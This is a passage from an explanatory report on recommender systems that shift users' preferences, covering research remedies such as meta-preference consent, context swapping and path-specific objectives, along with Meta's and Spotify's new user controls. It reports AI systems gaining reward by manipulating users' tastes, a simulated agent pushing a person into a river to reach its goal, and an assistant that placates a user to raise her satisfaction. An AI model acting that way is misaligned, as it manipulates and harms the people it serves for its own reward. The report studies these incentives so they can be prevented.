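The most cautious of the eight requires a policy to be at least as good as having no system, whichever of the person's possible states of mind does the judging. As an invented example, suppose that a year of recommendations could change a listener's tastes, and that the average value of a song to her is:

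| What the listener hears | Judged by her present tastes | Judged by her possible later tastes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No recommender | 1 | 1 |
| Mostly folk | 3 | 2 |
| Mostly jazz | 2 | 3 |
| Mostly novelty songs | 0 | 4 |

The rule excludes novelty songs, since she would now rather have no recommender. It allows folk and jazz and ranks both above no recommender, but it doesn't rank one above the other. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no useful policy passes, designers might ask whether they should build the system. They also doubt that there is a definitive answer to which preferences should count. But people manage to help one another acceptably without one, and the researchers hope AI systems can too.

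Bob's scores alone don't show that converting him is wrong. They would be the same for someone who hates exercise, takes it up under pressure and then can't do without it. Most people would judge that change differently, so their judgment must depend on something the scores leave out.

### Asking people what they want to like

Ashton and Franklin think the missing information is the person's meta-preferences, especially what the person wants their preferences to become. They cite work suggesting that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but won't change their wish to be healthy.

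Someone may be embarrassed by their love of a boy band and still want to keep it, so a service would need to ask people directly what tastes they want to have in the future. People also care how their tastes change. A listener might happily learn to love opera from a course they had chosen, but object if a service slipped arias into their playlists for the same purpose.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before recommending something it predicts will change a person. They compare this to film classification, which warns people about a film's content before they watch it. Listeners wouldn't tolerate being asked before every song, but a service could ask once whether they wanted to get into jazz. It could also show people what it had inferred about them. If it had inferred that someone liked 1970s musicals and they disagreed, it could treat their listening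 to those songs as an anomaly.

Asking for consent is difficult because the service must first forecast how a recommendation will affect someone, as Carroll and colleagues tried to do. A recommender might also change the meta-preferences themselves, and Ashton and Franklin say that nobody knows how easy this would be.

People can also disagree with their earlier selves. In another example from the 2024 paper, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. In her first request, she clearly stated what she wanted to want, but she may have good reasons for dropping it. An assistant that had spent months soothing her worries about her health because this made her more satisfied would be poorly placed to judge which request to follow.

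A service can use baselines and meta-preferences together. Comparing a shift with a baseline requires no answers from users, and a large distance from both safe shifts is a good reason to investigate. But this comparison can't distinguish education from manipulation, so the service still has to ask people what they wanted.

### Taking away the reward for changing people

Another approach tries to ensure that a recommender gains nothing by shifting its users, without deciding which shifts are good or bad. Krueger and colleagues designed a method called context swapping for systems in which an outer loop compares several learners and copies the more successful ones. Each learner works in one copy of the environment for a single step, then moves to another. If a learner sacrifices accuracy to make its users more predictable, the next learner to work with those users gets the benefit, so the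 sacrifice doesn't improve the first learner's standing in the comparison.

In the two small tests described earlier, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of learners without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten learners that still cooperated up to 20% of the time when the outer loop compared them after every step. Swapping also kept the Q-learning system from cooperating more than half the time.

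Swapping failed to prevent drift in the simulated news site. The copies of the site began with the same readers, but the readers then changed in different ways, so a learner arriving at a new copy had to predict people unlike those it had learned from. When Krueger and colleagues combined swapping with the outer loop, they found no significant effect on how fast or how far readers changed. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) repeated the simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Swapping at first slowed learning and therefore drift, but it later made the learners more accurate, and readers changed more overall. Each learner also returned to the same copies at regular intervals, so it could still benefit from its earlier influence.

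A company could try a version of this by moving users between competing models every day during an experiment. No model could then outperform the others by having changed its own users. But the experiment would also hide slow damage, such as the delayed fall in activity in Facebook's clickbait experiment.

Farquhar and colleagues propose changing what counts as a reward. The designers first name the parts of the world that the system shouldn't use as a means to an end, such as people's preferences. They then predict how those preferences would develop by default, for example by assuming that they stay the same or that recommendations are random. In training, they score each action as though preferences had followed that default course. Farquhar and colleagues call this a path-specific objective because it leaves out any reward the system would get through changes in the person's preferences.

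In the earlier folk and ambient example, a recommender with a discount factor of 0.95 scored higher by getting the listener used to ambient music. A path-specific objective that holds her tastes fixed scores every ambient track as if her probability of liking it were still 0.4. Always playing ambient music then scores 8.00, against 12.00 for folk, so changing her taste no longer raises the recommender's score.

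A system with a path-specific objective still responds to changes it caused by accident. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round and collects 1. But when the researchers made the path-specific agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path. Similarly, a recommender that had accidentally given someone a taste for ambient music would then serve that taste.

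On a simulated news site, path-specific objectives slowed the change in readers' interests with little loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. But they didn't stop this side effect, because the simulated readers grow more interested in whatever they see, and accurate recommendations keep showing them the same topics.

The method is therefore safe only if accidental influence is unlikely to do harm, which Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political preferences might be fairly stable, since people already face pressure from many directions. The experiment on X somewhat supports this for people's choice of party, but not for their views of current events.

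A real service would also struggle to calculate the objective. Beyond a single step, experiments can't measure how much of a reward came through changes in preferences, so engineers would have to simulate this or make further assumptions. They would need to observe people's preferences at least partly, and decide which ones the recommender may not exploit. The simulation let the recommender exploit readers' loyalty to the site, which a critic of addictive apps might object to.

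### Longer tests and more random recommendations

A more ordinary remedy is to evaluate recommenders over longer periods, though whether this helps depends on the kind of influence. In a clickbait example from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, a myopic recommender always chooses clickbait because its objective includes the immediate click but not the loss of trust that follows. A recommender that plans further ahead avoids clickbait. The Facebook and YouTube experiments described earlier also support longer evaluation, since the benefit of demoting low-quality posts and videos appeared only after months or years.

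But a longer horizon can also make it optimal to change someone, as with Bob and the listener who got used to ambient music. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple case with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change. If the average reward per step can be higher after the change than is ever possible without it, a recommender with a long enough horizon gets the most reward by changing the person. The gain eventually outweighs any initial loss of reward, because the loss occurs once and the gain continues indefinitely.

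Rewarding long-term engagement creates the danger, but companies can run longer tests without doing that. A year-long test that asked people at the start and end what they liked, and what they wanted to like, could reveal a shift that two weeks of play counts would miss. The Facebook and YouTube experiments measured activity, so they show that a longer time horizon helps with clickbait, but not that it prevents changes in taste.

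The evidence for adding more random recommendations is weaker. A little noise helps listeners in some models but speeds up the drift in their tastes in others. On the simulated news site, even an entirely random recommender caused some drift. The sleep-reminder campaign in China is the closest thing to a real test, but it did not measure people's tastes.

Random recommendations may be more useful as a source of data. A service that played random songs to a small share of its users would learn how people respond to music it rarely plays, and the forecasting method needs that data. The service could also compare those users with its forecast of the natural shift. They would hear a lot of music they disliked, so a company might prefer to randomise only a few of each person's songs, though this would make the comparison less reliable.

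### The controls that Meta and Spotify introduced

While researchers worked on simulations, companies gave users new ways to say what they want. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) announced a Facebook tool where people can list the topics they want to see and describe in their own words what they want more or less of. When someone marks a post as interesting or not, Facebook may ask why. Language models interpret the answers, and recommendations change within the same session.

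Meta has similar tools on its other services. According to Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, Instagram shows people the topics that Meta's AI has inferred they like and lets them remove or add topics. On Threads, people can post a request to the algorithm that stays in effect for three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*.

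Spotify announced a comparable feature in March 2026 and planned to test it first with paying subscribers in New Zealand. Spotify's *A New Era of Personalization* describes it as a way for listeners to see and correct the company's profile of their taste. The profile covers music, podcasts, audiobooks and listening habits during the day, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to let users edit the algorithm behind their personalized recommendations*. Ashton and Franklin proposed something similar, using the example of 1970s musicals.

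Meta's announcement gives no figures on how many people use its tool or how much it changes their feeds. The company says it combines written requests with everything it already infers from behaviour, so later clicks may override a request. Trattner argues that if someone asks a service to pause a topic for a month, the pause should last a month, even if they read one article about it in the meantime. He proposes simple tests, such as checking whether an excluded topic returns too early and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline.

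The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations, and requires the largest ones to offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling. Trattner notes that neither rule gives users a general right to reset their feeds. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend permanent resets and letting users give feedback that has a lasting effect on their recommendations, but the guidelines are voluntary.

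More control could also narrow what people hear. Hypebot's *Spotify’s New Taste Profile*, a commentary for the music trade, warns that listeners who ask only for 1990s alternative rock may shut out music they would have come to love. It also points out that people could remove children's songs and sleep sounds that had distorted their recommendations. Both effects are plausible, but the commentary has no data on either. The Twitter audit described earlier lends some support to the warning, because ranking tweets by users' stated preferences removed many that came from their political opponents.

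These controls have a more basic weakness as a defence against preference shifts. They let people correct a service that has misunderstood them, but a listener who has gradually come to love pop will find a profile full of pop accurate. Someone who hasn't noticed their taste changing also has no particular reason to open the settings. A control meant for this problem would ask people what they hoped to be listening to in a year, then show them their answer when the year was over.
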